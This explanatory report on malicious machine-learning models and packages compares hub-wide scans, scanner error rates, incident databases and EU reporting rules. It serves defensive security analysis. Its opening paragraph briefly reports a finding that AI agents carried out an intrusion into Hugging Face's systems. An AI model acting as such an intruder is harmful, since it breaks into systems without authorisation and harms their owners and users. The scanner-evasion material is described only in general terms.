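The announcement changed the explanation of who was behind the intrusion and why. It did not overturn Hugging Face's account of how the intruder got in and what it reached, or its finding that AI agents had carried out the intrusion. Hugging Face could establish those facts from its own systems without knowing who was responsible. Articles from those five days need correcting if they classified the case as a hostile group's attack on AI, but not if they covered only how the intruder got in and which systems were affected.

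## Scans of entire model hubs and their error rates

The finds described so far show that people upload malicious models, but not how common such models are. To work that out, a reader needs to know how many models were examined. JFrog's annual count of 495 malicious models on Hugging Face would be about 1% of the total if the company had examined fifty thousand models, but less than 0.02% if it had examined three million. A scan of a whole hub, or of the uploads from a given period, supplies this total and therefore a base rate, the share of examined items that are actually malicious. These shares are tiny, so a rate per 100,000 models is easier to read than a percentage. Düzgün's five malicious models among 226,310 GGUF repositories, for example, come to 2.2 per 100,000.

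Other scans of Hugging Face have produced rates from about 1 to more than 3,000 per 100,000. Most of that spread comes from differences in what each team counted, and some comes from scanner errors.

### Two scanners from 2024

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes MalHug, a scanner that ran for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug extracts the code from a model file without running it and checks, for example, whether details about the user's computer could reach a function that sends data over the network. It found 91 malicious models among 705,991 repositories, or 12.9 per 100,000. Of those repositories, 133,058 contained only a description and a settings file, with no model, and excluding them raises the rate to 15.9 per 100,000.

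The denominator matters even more for datasets. MalHug found nine malicious scripts among 176,386 datasets, or 5.1 per 100,000. Only 6,578 of the datasets contained a script, and among those the rate was 137 per 100,000.

Zhao and colleagues identified some of the 91 models as proofs of concept by reading the code. Ten models came from a single account, star23, which labelled them "for research use" and warned people not to download them. They still opened reverse shells to real servers in several countries. A scan can't establish who controlled those servers, so it can't determine whether the models were attacks or experiments.

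Zhao and colleagues found more malicious uploads from the first half of 2024 than from earlier periods and suggested that attacks were escalating. The evidence for this is weak because they scanned what was online in July 2024, and the hub had had more time to find and delete older malicious models. The hub was also growing quickly, so more uploads of every kind were recent.

ModelTracer, an academic tool from the same year, monitored each model as it loaded and flagged those that started programs, opened network connections or changed file permissions. Ali and Case (2026) report in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* that 84% of the flagged models were false alarms, because ordinary models do some of these things too.

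Both scans are now history. Hugging Face had about 761,000 models in July 2024 and has more than tripled in size since.

### ModelShield's scan of 145,000 models

The most informative scan so far is by Ali and Case. Their tool, ModelShield, loads each model on an isolated Linux machine, gives it a made-up input such as a random image, and records the program's requests to the operating system. It compares these requests with 195 harmful patterns. The pattern for a reverse shell, for instance, is opening a connection to an outside address, tying the program's input and output to that connection, and starting a command shell.

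ModelShield runs each model it checks, so one copy can check only about 4,900 models a day and would need nearly two years for the 3.27 million repositories that Düzgün scanned. Ali and Case instead scanned models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, a data-science platform. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, and described two of them as real-world malware. By 19 August they had scanned a further 224,164 models on Hugging Face and found 105 more malicious ones, again including two real-world samples.

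The rates on Hugging Face are therefore:

41 ÷ 105,000 ≈ 39 malicious models per 100,000 in the first scan

105 ÷ 224,164 ≈ 47 per 100,000 in the second

4 ÷ 329,164 ≈ 1.2 real-world samples per 100,000 in both together.

The last figure is very uncertain because it rests on four cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 3 per 100,000 models.

The first rate is three times MalHug's, but this doesn't mean that malicious models became three times as common. Ali and Case scanned new uploads and caught each of the 41 within 23 days, before the hub had much time to remove them, whereas MalHug scanned all the models that had accumulated and had not been removed. The two tools also detect different things.

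### What the other 39 models were

Ali and Case published the names of the 41 models, and at least 31 of the names indicate the model's purpose by including "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept). Four accounts uploaded 22 of the models, and one account uploaded nine, all presented as ways to get past a scanner.

Rewards may explain much of this activity. In October 2024 Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face, started a programme for outside researchers to report "Model File Vulnerabilities". Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) describes the programme as part of a bug bounty, which pays people for the flaws they find, and mentions more than 200 reports in the first months. One of the 41 models has a name that begins with "mfv", which fits the initials of "Model File Vulnerabilities". If bounty hunters uploaded many of these models, a security company's rewards can increase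 the number of "malicious models" on the hub even when attacks have not increased.

A model can count as malicious for a trivial action. One of the 41, tabular-playground, runs a command that normally just creates an empty file. ModelShield at first classified it as benign. Ali and Case added a pattern for it after they had GPT-5.5 look through the records of 10,000 models that the tool had classified as benign.

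When ModelShield detected them, 35 of the 41 models had no downloads, and the other six had 424 in total. The most downloaded, with 192, was a proof of concept. A rate per 100,000 uploads is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a given download, since most people download well-known models instead.

One of the two models that Ali and Case describe as real-world malware is the "Qwen2" impostor that halaali198 reported in March. ModelShield's code is on GitHub under the same user name, so the March report and the scan should count as one source. The other model, which had no downloads, collected environment variables and details of the computer and sent them to four outside addresses.

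Even these two may have been tests. The first came from an account called LQCTestingSpace, and the second was called "test-lora-weights". Ali and Case had good grounds for treating them as real, since both were disguised as ordinary models and contacted outside servers. But they inferred the purpose from the code and the disguise, which a researcher could also have produced.

One of the two later samples was disguised as a version of MiniLM, a small language model, and started a command shell when it loaded. ModelShield detected it within an hour of the upload, when it already had 126 downloads. Automated tools probably made most of them, since 126 people are unlikely to have found an unknown model so quickly. The other sample was disguised as a Llama model, searched the administrator's command history for passwords and opened a reverse shell.

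The make-up of the 41 also helps to explain why Ali and Case found none on ModelScope or Kaggle. At Hugging Face's rate, they should have found about 12 malicious models on ModelScope and four on Kaggle, so the difference is probably not just luck. People who want to test Hugging Face's scanners have little reason to upload anything to ModelScope. At 1.2 real-world samples per 100,000 models, fewer than one would be expected among ModelScope's 30,000, so finding none is almost no evidence about attackers there. ModelScope later had to delete accounts behind the Qwen2 impostors that Pluto Security found.

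### From 352,000 issues to four pieces of malware

By 1 April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories on Hugging Face and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. The often-cited 352,000 is a count of issues, averaging almost seven per affected model, so the 51,700 is the number to compare with other scans.

| Source | What was counted | Number | Examined | Per 100,000 |
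|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, April 2025 | Models with an "unsafe/suspicious" issue | 51,700 | 1.41 million repositories | 3,667 |
| Protect AI, an earlier count | Models that use functions able to run arbitrary code | 3,354 | More than 400,000 models | Under 839 |
| Ali and Case, March to August 2026 | Malicious models | 146 | 329,164 models | 44 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Malicious models | 91 | 705,991 repositories | 13 |
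| Ali and Case, March to August 2026 | Real-world malware | 4 | 329,164 models | 1.2 |

If Protect AI counted model versions rather than repositories, its first rate falls to 1,157 per 100,000. That is still 26 times Ali and Case's rate for malicious models and nearly a thousand times their rate for real-world malware.

Differences in definition explain most of the gap. Protect AI treats the ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", because an attacker can make harmful code look innocent. This rule is sensible for deciding which files to block, but it counts models that could run harmful code, which include many ordinary pickle files.

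Protect AI publishes its findings in its Insights DB database. Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* explains that the database labels models safe, unsafe or suspicious, and that users can dispute a label. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) took 16,977 flagged models from the database in January 2026 and called them "vulnerable", which is not one of its labels. They found 3,757 of these models mentioned in the code of more than 5,000 open-source repositories. One of these models, used for sentiment analysis, had over 655,000 downloads.

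These results make sense if a flag marks a file format or function that an attacker could abuse. If a flag meant malware, thousands of projects would be openly using malicious models, which would be very surprising. The fall from 51,700 models to 16,977 in nine months isn't evidence that the hub became safer, because the two counts may differ in which labels they include or how they treat deleted repositories.

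JFrog (2025) examined every Hugging Face model that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and judged more than 96% of the marks to be false alarms. Many were due to getattr, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but image-recognition models use it to fetch their own processing steps. JFrog also counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month.

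JFrog was introducing a competing scanner, so it had an interest in making the existing ones look bad. But Zhao and colleagues confirm its account of getattr. They found 3,775 uses of the function in model files, none of them malicious.

JFrog's definition of malicious is also broad. It saw "clear malicious intent" in a model that opened the Windows calculator, a traditional way for researchers to prove they can run a command. So even with false alarms removed, a count of "malicious" models may include harmless files.

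### What ModelShield's recall of 56% means

To measure a scanner's errors, researchers need files they already know to be benign or malicious. Kellas and colleagues built such a set for PickleBall, their tool for loading pickle models safely. It contains 252 popular benign models made with 16 libraries, 82 malicious files that two earlier scanners had found on Hugging Face, and two malicious files the researchers made to evade scanners.

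Ali and Case ran their own tool, ModelShield, and several others on this set. Another team had chosen the files, which makes for a better test than if Ali and Case had chosen them. ModelShield's patterns may already have reflected some of these files, since Ali and Case based the patterns partly on malicious models that others had reported.

ModelShield raised no false alarms on the 252 benign files. It caught 47 of the 84 malicious ones, a recall of 56%. Recall is the share of malicious items that a detector flags, so on the face of it the tool missed almost half. Ali and Case went through the 37 misses one by one:

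- 23 files ran but did nothing harmful. Sixteen of them only printed text, and four wrote harmless files with names like YOUAREHACKED.txt.
- Nine needed something the test machine lacked. Four were for Windows, and five needed extra Python packages.
- Four were broken or needed a file that was missing.
- One contained no planted code at all and had the wrong label.

Of the 84 files labelled malicious, 24 (29%) would have harmed nobody. This hardly matters for PickleBall, which is supposed to block any unexpected function, including one that prints text, but it matters a lot for ModelShield, which looks for harmful behaviour. Leaving out those 24 files raises ModelShield's recall to 47 of 60, or 78%. When Ali and Case installed the missing packages, ModelShield caught five more, which would make it 87%.

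All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Ali and Case stress that none of the misses was a classification error, because in each case the tool had recorded no harmful behaviour to classify. This is useful to someone who wants to improve ModelShield, but a Windows user would still have received no warning about the four Windows files.

The test set also makes scanners look better than they are, because all but two of its malicious files had already been found by an earlier scanner. Files that every scanner missed couldn't be included.

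### Why most alarms are false

Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious. A scanner can have high precision in a test and very low precision on a real hub, even if its error rates are the same in both.

PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses in its own checks, caught 79 of the 84 malicious files in Ali and Case's test, a recall of 94%. It also raised false alarms on 16 of the 252 benign files, or 6.3%. Its precision in the test was

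79 ÷ (79 + 16) ≈ 83%.

But a quarter of the files in the test were malicious. Suppose that the same scanner checks 10,000 models of which only 8 are malicious:

8 × 79/84 ≈ 7.5 correct alarms

9,992 × 16/252 ≈ 634 false alarms

7.5 ÷ (7.5 + 634) ≈ 1.2% precision.

The scanner hasn't become any worse. There are simply so many benign models that a small share of them far outnumbers the malicious ones.

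The table applies the same calculation to the other tools that Ali and Case tested.

| Tool | Caught, of 84 | False alarms, of 252 | Precision in the test | Precision with 8 malicious in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 83% | 1.2% |
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 82% | 1.1% |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 47% | 0.2% |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 0.8% | Below 0.01% |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 100% | Between about 4% and 100% |

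Kellas and colleagues got exactly the same result for ModelScan when they tested it themselves. Fickling did so badly because it couldn't read the container that PyTorch uses for its model files.

The figure of 8 in 10,000 comes from Ali and Case, who ran the four scanners other than ModelShield on 10,000 of their models. Between them, the scanners flagged 565. Ali and Case inspected these by hand and found that 8 were malicious, so the scanners' combined precision was 1.4%.

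This is very close to the calculated 1.2%, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the calculation takes its base rate from the same check. Only the number of false alarms is a real prediction. The calculation gives 634 for PickleScan alone, while the four scanners together produced 557. For ModelAudit alone, the test results would imply about 3,600. The benign files in the test were all popular pickle models, which contain more that scanners might flag than an average upload does, so error rates from one sample don't reliably apply to another.

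The count of 8 malicious models is also a minimum, because Ali and Case inspected only the models that at least one scanner had flagged. They could have missed malicious models among the remaining 9,435. But even if the scanners had flagged twice as many malicious models, their precision would still have been below 3%.

JFrog's figure of more than 96% false alarms implies a precision below 4%, which is in the same range. Everyone who published these measurements was also presenting an alternative to existing scanners and so had a reason to emphasise the errors. But they used different samples and methods, and the rarity of malicious models alone makes low precision very likely. A reader who knows only that a scanner flagged a model should assume it is probably harmless until someone has looked at the code.

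A scanner can raise no false alarms on a few hundred benign files and still raise many on a whole hub. ModelTracer wrongly flagged none of the 252 benign files in Kellas and colleagues' test, yet 84% of its alarms on Hugging Face were false. A tool that wrongly flags 1.2% of benign models has about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of 252. On 10,000 benign models, it would raise about 120 false alarms.

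This is why the table gives such a wide range for ModelShield. Its true false-alarm rate is probably far below 1.2%, since at that rate Ali and Case would have had more than 1,200 false alarms to check in the first Hugging Face scan. They write in their conference poster, *The Model Is the Malware*, that they confirmed all detections by hand. They may mean that every alarm was correct, or that they checked the alarms and reported only the correct ones.

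### Malicious models that scanners miss

The scanners that raise too many alarms also miss malicious models. Of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found in its first scan, ModelScan detected 12 (29%), PickleScan 23 (56%), Fickling 33 (80%) and ModelAudit 38 (93%). When Ali and Case scanned them, Hugging Face's malware check had flagged six outright and one in part.

These percentages don't fairly measure how well the scanners would detect ordinary malware. At least ten of the 41 files have names that refer to bypassing ModelScan, so its 29% partly reflects files that people built to evade it. ModelShield's score of 41 out of 41 is uninformative because the list consists of what it found. The results also depend heavily on file types. Fickling caught 2% of the malicious files in the PickleBall set but 80% of these.

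Most misses occur because scanners of this kind compare the functions that a file calls with a list of dangerous ones, so they pass a harmful file that uses a function missing from the list. Some also can't open certain compressed files. Ali and Case tried 29 published ways of exploiting such gaps, and none of the four scanners caught all 29. A count from these scanners is therefore a minimum, and is most likely to leave out attackers who test their files before uploading them.

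ModelShield can miss code that waits for a certain date or input, or code that runs only on Windows. The six anthfu repositories that HiddenLayer found appeared during ModelShield's first scan but aren't among the 41. Their malware was in a separate script, and ModelShield loads only model files.

In the check on 10,000 models, ModelShield caught five of the eight malicious ones. Of the three it missed, two crashed the software loading them, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing with it. If ModelShield missed three in eight everywhere, the count of malicious models would rise from 146 to about 234, or 71 per 100,000. This is a loose estimate from eight cases, and it can't include models that every tool missed.

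Missed models still can't explain the gap between the scans. ModelShield would have to have missed almost 99 of every 100 malicious models for the true rate to reach Protect AI's 3,667 per 100,000. The rate for real-world malware is harder to correct because it is based on four models, none of which was hidden well enough to escape ModelShield for more than three days.

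## Incident databases and official records

Threat reports often describe attacks on AI components as frequent and growing. Public databases, many of them run by governments and non-profit organisations, offer only a limited check on this claim. They confirm several individual attacks, including both LiteLLM compromises, but they hardly cover model hubs and almost never identify a victim. Many entries also repeat one another or the threat reports a reader might want to check.

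### Databases of flaws and malicious packages

The Python Packaging Authority (PyPA), a volunteer group that maintains pip and related tools, runs an advisory database for packages on PyPI. OSV, a search service run by Google, combines the PyPA entries with those of many other databases.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) reproduces the PyPA entry for LiteLLM's March compromise. The entry came out at 16:15 UTC on the day of the attack and credits Callum McMahon as reporter, Kamil Mańkowski as analyst and Mike Fiedler, PyPI's safety and security engineer, as coordinator. Fiedler could consult the registry's own records, so the entry is more than a summary of press coverage.

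The same database also lists ordinary vulnerabilities, which are programming mistakes that an attacker could exploit. For example, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026) describes a login bypass in LiteLLM that did not affect most installations, and it mentions no attack. Counting all of LiteLLM's entries as attacks would therefore overstate the number of attacks.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a separate repository for malicious packages. When the repository opened in October 2023, Brown and Harush Kadouri (2023) explained that registries usually delete a malicious package and its metadata, often leaving no public record. According to DevGuard's *OSSF Malicious Packages*, a package belongs in the repository if installing or using it compromises a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity. Unintentional flaws don't count. Outsiders can submit reports,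 and OpenSSF's *How to contribute* requires a review of every submission. Automated detection systems also supply many reports.

GitHub's advisory database used to list malware only for npm. *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that it now imports OpenSSF's reports for eight package registries, including PyPI. GitHub publishes these reports without first reviewing each one, because a delay of days would help attackers. If an import is unusually large, the system stops and alerts staff. Staff can also undo a whole batch at once. These precautions limit the damage from bad data but don't verify individual reports.

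None of the eight registries is a model hub, and PyPA's database covers only PyPI. A malicious model on Hugging Face therefore falls outside the scope of both databases, however well documented it is.

### CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Each entry has a number from CVE, the international system for identifying software flaws, and a deadline by which federal agencies must deal with the flaw. A listing is much stronger evidence of attacks than an ordinary vulnerability record, but it gives few details about them. The Trivy listing, as copied by CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's incident response centre, gives the product, the type of weakness and the relevant dates, but it doesn't identify any victims and marks use by ransomware groups as "Unknown".

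CISA added LiteLLM flaws to the catalogue at least three times in 2026. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) describes one that let attackers read LiteLLM's database. Attackers began exploiting the flaw within days of its disclosure in April. In June, The Hacker News (2026) reported that CISA had added another, which let any logged-in user run commands on the server. Another LiteLLM flaw was among the seven additions on 2 September.

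These listings are good evidence that attackers target servers running LiteLLM. They don't show that anyone planted code in it, since the flaws were mistakes in LiteLLM's own code that exposed even companies with untampered copies.

News coverage can make such additions seem more specific to AI than they are. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) names six affected products, but only LiteLLM is made specifically to handle AI models. Starlette is a general web framework that LiteLLM's proxy uses. The other products include a telephone system and a remote-access appliance.

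The catalogue includes the Trivy attack, although it was a malicious release and not a coding mistake. MITRE's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026) shows that GitHub issued the CVE number and published the record on 23 March, four days after the attack and one day before the LiteLLM compromise. CISA added it on 26 March. The change log in *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), shows that analysts later added the two poisoned LiteLLM versions to the list of affected software, so the entry lists the LiteLLM attack as part of the Trivy case.

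### Collections of AI incidents

MITRE runs the ATLAS catalogue of attack techniques, publishes case studies, and operates a scheme for sharing information about incidents. The public case studies in ATLAS include researchers' exercises as well as real attacks.

The sharing scheme could hold details that other databases lack. MITRE (2024) designed it to record the affected AI components, systems and users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. Anyone can submit a case, but MITRE shares the anonymised data only with a community of trusted contributors, so outsiders can't currently look up a case to check a company's report. MITRE (2025) planned to speed up the sharing and to use real-world observations to update ATLAS.

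The AI Incident Database, which a non-profit organisation edits, collects public reports of harm or near-harm in which an AI system played a part. An editor could reasonably include or leave out a poisoned library such as LiteLLM, because the malware in it stole passwords without any AI system having to misbehave.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor based on news articles. Its entry on the March attack, *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026), classifies the attack as an incident with realised harm, including harm to "Human or fundamental rights". But the entry's summary and reasoning are both labelled as AI-generated, and it names no victim. It is dated 24 March, a week before Mercor confirmed a breach. The entry is useful for finding press coverage, but its classification adds no evidence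 that anyone was harmed.

Verizon, the American telecommunications company, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publish broader annual statistics, but their categories fit this question poorly. For example, a breach with "third-party involvement" can start with almost any supplier, such as a payroll company that loses its customers' data, so that category could grow without any attack on a machine-learning dependency.

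### Eight attacks checked against the records

The table compares eight attacks with entries in these databases as of early December 2026. The check covered selected entries in OSV, NVD, and the GitHub, GitLab, Safety and OECD databases, along with news reports of CISA's additions. It did not include a search of the ATLAS case studies or the AI Incident Database. An entry marked "Not looked up" may well exist.

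One of the Telnyx entries comes from GitLab's *Telnyx has malicious code in PyPI versions 4.87.1 and 4.87.2*. The Mistral case comes from a notice in which LiteLLM told its users that a poisoned library for calling models from the French company Mistral had not affected them.

| Attack | Entry | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious Trivy release, 19 March 2026 | NVD, and CISA's catalogue from 26 March | GitHub's CVE record, and CISA's judgement that attackers had exploited it |
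| Malicious LiteLLM releases, 24 March | PyPA, OpenSSF, GitHub, Safety and OECD | PyPI staff, FutureSearch, automated analysis and news articles |
| Malicious Telnyx releases, 27 March | PyPA (PYSEC-2026-3) and GitLab | PyPI staff working with Telnyx |
| Attacks through a LiteLLM flaw, April | CISA's catalogue from May | CISA's judgement, without published evidence |
| Fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face, May | Outside the scope of PyPA's and GitHub's databases | HiddenLayer's report |
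| Malicious Mistral library, 11 May | Not looked up | Aikido Security, according to LiteLLM |
| Malicious LiteLLM release, 21 October | OpenSSF, as an addition to its March entry | Examination of the package, and a feed from Amazon |
| Qwen2 impostors on Hugging Face, October | Outside the scope of PyPA's and GitHub's databases | Pluto Security's report |

Five of the eight have at least one entry, and all five involve established software whose maintainers could confirm what had happened. For the two attacks on Hugging Face, readers still depend on the security company that found them and on whatever the hub confirms.

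Four of the five recorded cases establish that there was a malicious release, and the other establishes that a vulnerability was exploited. None of the entries documents a particular victim's loss, not even Mercor's.

### Many entries, few independent sources

The March attack on LiteLLM has many entries, but much of their text is copied, as their shared typing errors show. The number of entries therefore makes the attack look better confirmed than it is.

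GitHub's advisory, preserved in GCVE's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026), cites PyPA's advisory and FutureSearch's article. It tells users to revoke their passwords and "rotate thema ccordingly". The same typo appears in *PyPI* (2026), an entry in the database of Safety, a company that sells a tool for blocking malicious packages. PyPA's current text has the correct spelling, but PyPA revised it about two hours after GitHub published, so the typo probably came from PyPA's earlier version.

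Another entry, Safety's *SFTY-20260324-33085* (2026), contains the misspelled phrase "attcker controlled domain", as does a passage from Google's security team in OpenSSF's entry. Schaumann (2026) also pasted the full PyPA advisory below a short warning in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, a post to a security mailing list. This copying is useful because it gets a warning to more people, but a reader who finds the same advisory in four places has still found only one account.

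NVD's additions about LiteLLM aren't independent either. They link to PyPA's advisory and to a discussion on LiteLLM's own GitHub page. NVD's analysts marked two links to the malicious code as broken and a Wiz article as "Not Applicable". The article is about the attack on KICS, a different tool, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) shows that PyPA cites it too. A long reference list can therefore include sources that don't support the entry.

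A database entry confirms a report only if someone behind the entry examined the package or had relevant logs. An entry that cites only a security company's blog shows only that a database editor accepted the blog's claim or that an automatic import copied it.

OpenSSF's entry passes this test for March. OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026) includes a result from OpenSSF's Package Analysis project, which automatically runs packages and watches what they do. The project classified LiteLLM 1.82.8 as malicious because it executed suspicious commands. The result is timestamped 11:15 UTC, 23 minutes after the upload and 43 minutes before McMahon's report to PyPI. If the timestamp marks when the analysis finished, the system can't have copied FutureSearch.

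The result doesn't seem to have protected anyone at the time. The entry gives its publication date as 11:15 on 24 March, but OpenSSF's database didn't import the result until 26 March. The earliest import of any report in the entry was at 22:11 on 24 March, about ten hours after FutureSearch's public warning. A reader who relied on the publication date would wrongly think OpenSSF had warned the public first.

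The October part of the same entry lists three malicious files in LiteLLM 1.107.0, with their hashes, and notes that the project's published source code did not contain them. It also reports that the malware collected the settings of AI coding tools along with the usual passwords and keys. Yet the feed credited for this version, from Amazon's security scanner, describes the version as harmless and reports no suspicious start-up files. Amazon's description looks like an automated summary that missed the added files. Of the entry's three feeds, two cover the March attack, and the only one for October contradicts the entry's description.

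The records also differ on when the March malware ran. According to PyPA's entry, it ran when a program imported any part of LiteLLM. According to PyPI's incident report, it ran on installation. OpenSSF's entry attributes the .pth method to both versions. None of these descriptions fits both versions, since only 1.82.8 had the .pth file. The entries are reliable for their main purpose, which is identifying the versions to avoid. Finding out whether the malware ran on a particular machine requires a full technical analysis.

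### Do the databases show that attacks are growing?

Incident databases and official records show that serious attacks on machine-learning software happened several times in 2026, and CISA's additions suggest that attackers were repeatedly interested in LiteLLM. This supports the weaker claim in threat reports, that such attacks happen. The stronger claim, that they are becoming more common, is much harder to establish because the databases changed during the year.

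PyPA's numbering is the clearest example of why record numbers can't be read as a count of attacks. The March attack on LiteLLM was number 2 for 2026, and the login flaw published on 29 June was number 388. By 23 July the numbers had reached 3,478, in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478* (2026), which describes a minor LiteLLM flaw. If each number were an attack, there would have been about 3,090 attacks in 24 days, after fewer than 400 in the preceding three months.

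A bulk import of existing advisories is a far more likely explanation for this growth, none of which need involve a malicious package. The login flaw's entry is laid out like a GitHub advisory, with headings such as "Impact" and "Patches", and links to the original. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026), from 13 July, also describes an ordinary LiteLLM vulnerability under an "Impact" heading.

GitHub's expansion from one registry to eight also makes growth in malware hard to measure. Its database will contain far more Python malware than before, simply because GitHub used to leave Python out. OpenSSF's repository started with more than 15,000 reports and has grown daily since, but it also keeps gaining sources. To measure growth, somebody would have to apply the same detection method to the same registry over several years and divide the number of malicious packages found by the number of new packages.

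These records also have no agreed label for machine-learning dependencies. LiteLLM obviously qualifies. Trivy is a general security scanner, but the attack on it led to LiteLLM's compromise, so an analyst could defend including or excluding it. A company could raise its count of "attacks on AI" considerably by including every general tool that AI developers use.

### Estimating the cases nobody recorded

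Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many cases appear on none of the lists by using capture-recapture, a method that comes from counting animals. A biologist marks some of the fish in a lake, returns them, and later checks what share of a new catch is marked. If half the catch is marked, the biologist probably marked about half the fish in the lake.

With two lists of attacks, the estimate is

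N = n1 × n2 / m

where n1 and n2 are the numbers of cases on the lists, m is the number that appear on both, and N is the estimated total.

Suppose that one database lists 20 attacks and another lists 15, with 10 in common. The second database found 10 of the 20 attacks on the first list, or half. If it finds half of all attacks, its 15 cases imply a total of 30:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the lists contain 25 different attacks (20 + 15 − 10), so about five are missing from both.

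The calculation assumes that the lists are independent. Now suppose that the second database copied five of the ten shared cases from the first and would otherwise have missed them. Its own work found only ten cases, five of them shared:

20 × 10 / 5 = 40.

The number of known attacks is still 25, but the estimate of unrecorded attacks has risen from 5 to 15. Copying between lists increases their overlap, which makes them look more complete than they are and makes the estimate of unrecorded attacks too low.

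The malware databases have this problem. When GitHub tested its import, more than half of the new npm reports reaching OpenSSF each month had originally come from GitHub. GitHub could exclude them because OpenSSF records the origin of each report. An analyst could use the same labels to correct a capture-recapture estimate, though perhaps not fully. OpenSSF's other sources might have found some of the copied packages anyway, so counting every copied package as one OpenSSF would have missed would make the estimate too high. In the invented example, the answer would then lie between 30 and 40.

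Even when lists don't copy from each other, some attacks are much easier to find than others. Every list will include a poisoned release of LiteLLM, but a malicious model with 12 downloads may be missing from all of them. The overlap then consists mostly of famous cases, so the estimate is again too low.

Poor matching makes the estimate too high. If the analyst fails to notice that five of the ten shared attacks appear under different names, m falls to 5 and the estimate doubles to 60. Comparing lists with different scopes can also inflate the estimate. PyPA's database and a list of malicious Hugging Face models would have almost no entries in common, but that wouldn't mean huge numbers of attacks remained hidden.

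### Why cases go missing

Most organisations that install a malicious package have no general duty to say so publicly. They may have to tell a regulator if personal data leaks, but those reports often stay private. Contracts can require a supplier to keep a customer's breach confidential, and a company's lawyers may advise it to disclose as little as possible.

Many victims never learn of a theft, because the malware rarely freezes their computer, as it did McMahon's. PyPI warns that a thief can use a long-lived publishing token long after stealing it, even if nobody detected the theft. By then, the logs that would have connected the token's use to the theft may be gone.

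According to NVD, Trivy's maintainers disclosed an earlier compromise on 1 March and replaced their credentials over several days instead of all at once. An attacker who still held one valid token could have used it to steal the replacements. The malicious Trivy and LiteLLM releases followed later that month. A company breached through LiteLLM might record only a stolen password, and a database might never connect the company's loss to the mistake at Trivy weeks earlier.

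### Why other cases are counted twice

Counting database entries can also overstate the number of attacks, because one attack can have several entries. Safety has three for the March attack on LiteLLM. The two mentioned above repeat text from other databases, and the third, *SFTY-20260324-28516* (2026), has its own description.

OpenSSF's entry, by contrast, puts the March and October attacks under one number, although they happened seven months apart and the attackers got in by different routes. Both approaches are fine for security tools, which only need a list of versions to block, but counting the entries in either database doesn't give the number of attacks.

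Campaigns that affect many packages can distort totals even more. According to LiteLLM, the attack that reached Mistral's library on 11 May involved more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI. A database with one entry per package would count this single campaign more than 172 times. Each entry matters to the people who use that package, but the total is a poor measure of how many groups are attacking or how often.

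Some reports are wrong. OpenSSF keeps a folder of withdrawn reports, and GitHub had to design its import to handle a package being flagged one day and cleared two days later. A total copied from the database before a correction may remain in a company's annual report for years.

### The EU's new reporting duty

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may eventually improve the record because it makes some reporting compulsory. The European Commission announced in *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) that the reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. They apply to manufacturers of software and other products with digital elements sold in the EU. Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform for submitting notifications was running by 14 September.

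A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. It has 72 hours to submit a notification with an initial assessment. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, and the final report on an incident is due one month after the 72-hour notification.

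A malicious release could easily qualify as a severe incident. An earlier version of ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) counts as severe any incident that has put malicious code into a product or a user's systems, or is capable of doing so, even if no user has suffered a loss. A complete set of notifications would therefore include some failed attacks.

The October attack on LiteLLM happened 40 days after the duty began, but the rules for open-source software differ. Organisations that support free software without selling it as a product, which the law calls open-source software stewards, don't have to report until 11 December 2027. LiteLLM has a commercial business, but the attacker poisoned its free release, so its obligations depend on legal details that the public record doesn't settle. Outsiders also can't check whether it sent a notification, because notifications go to a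 national response team and ENISA, not to the public.

So far the reporting duty has produced no public statistics for checking the threat reports. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page, which describes a software upgrade on 20 October, doesn't give the number of notifications. ENISA will add fixed vulnerabilities to its public European Vulnerability Database, but its first report on trends isn't due until September 2028.

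That report will probably show more notifications in its later months for reasons unrelated to attackers. Open-source stewards will join in December 2027, ENISA plans to open the platform to voluntary reports, including near misses, and companies will be more familiar with the rules. The most useful figures would separate exploited flaws from malicious releases and compare the same kinds of manufacturer over time.

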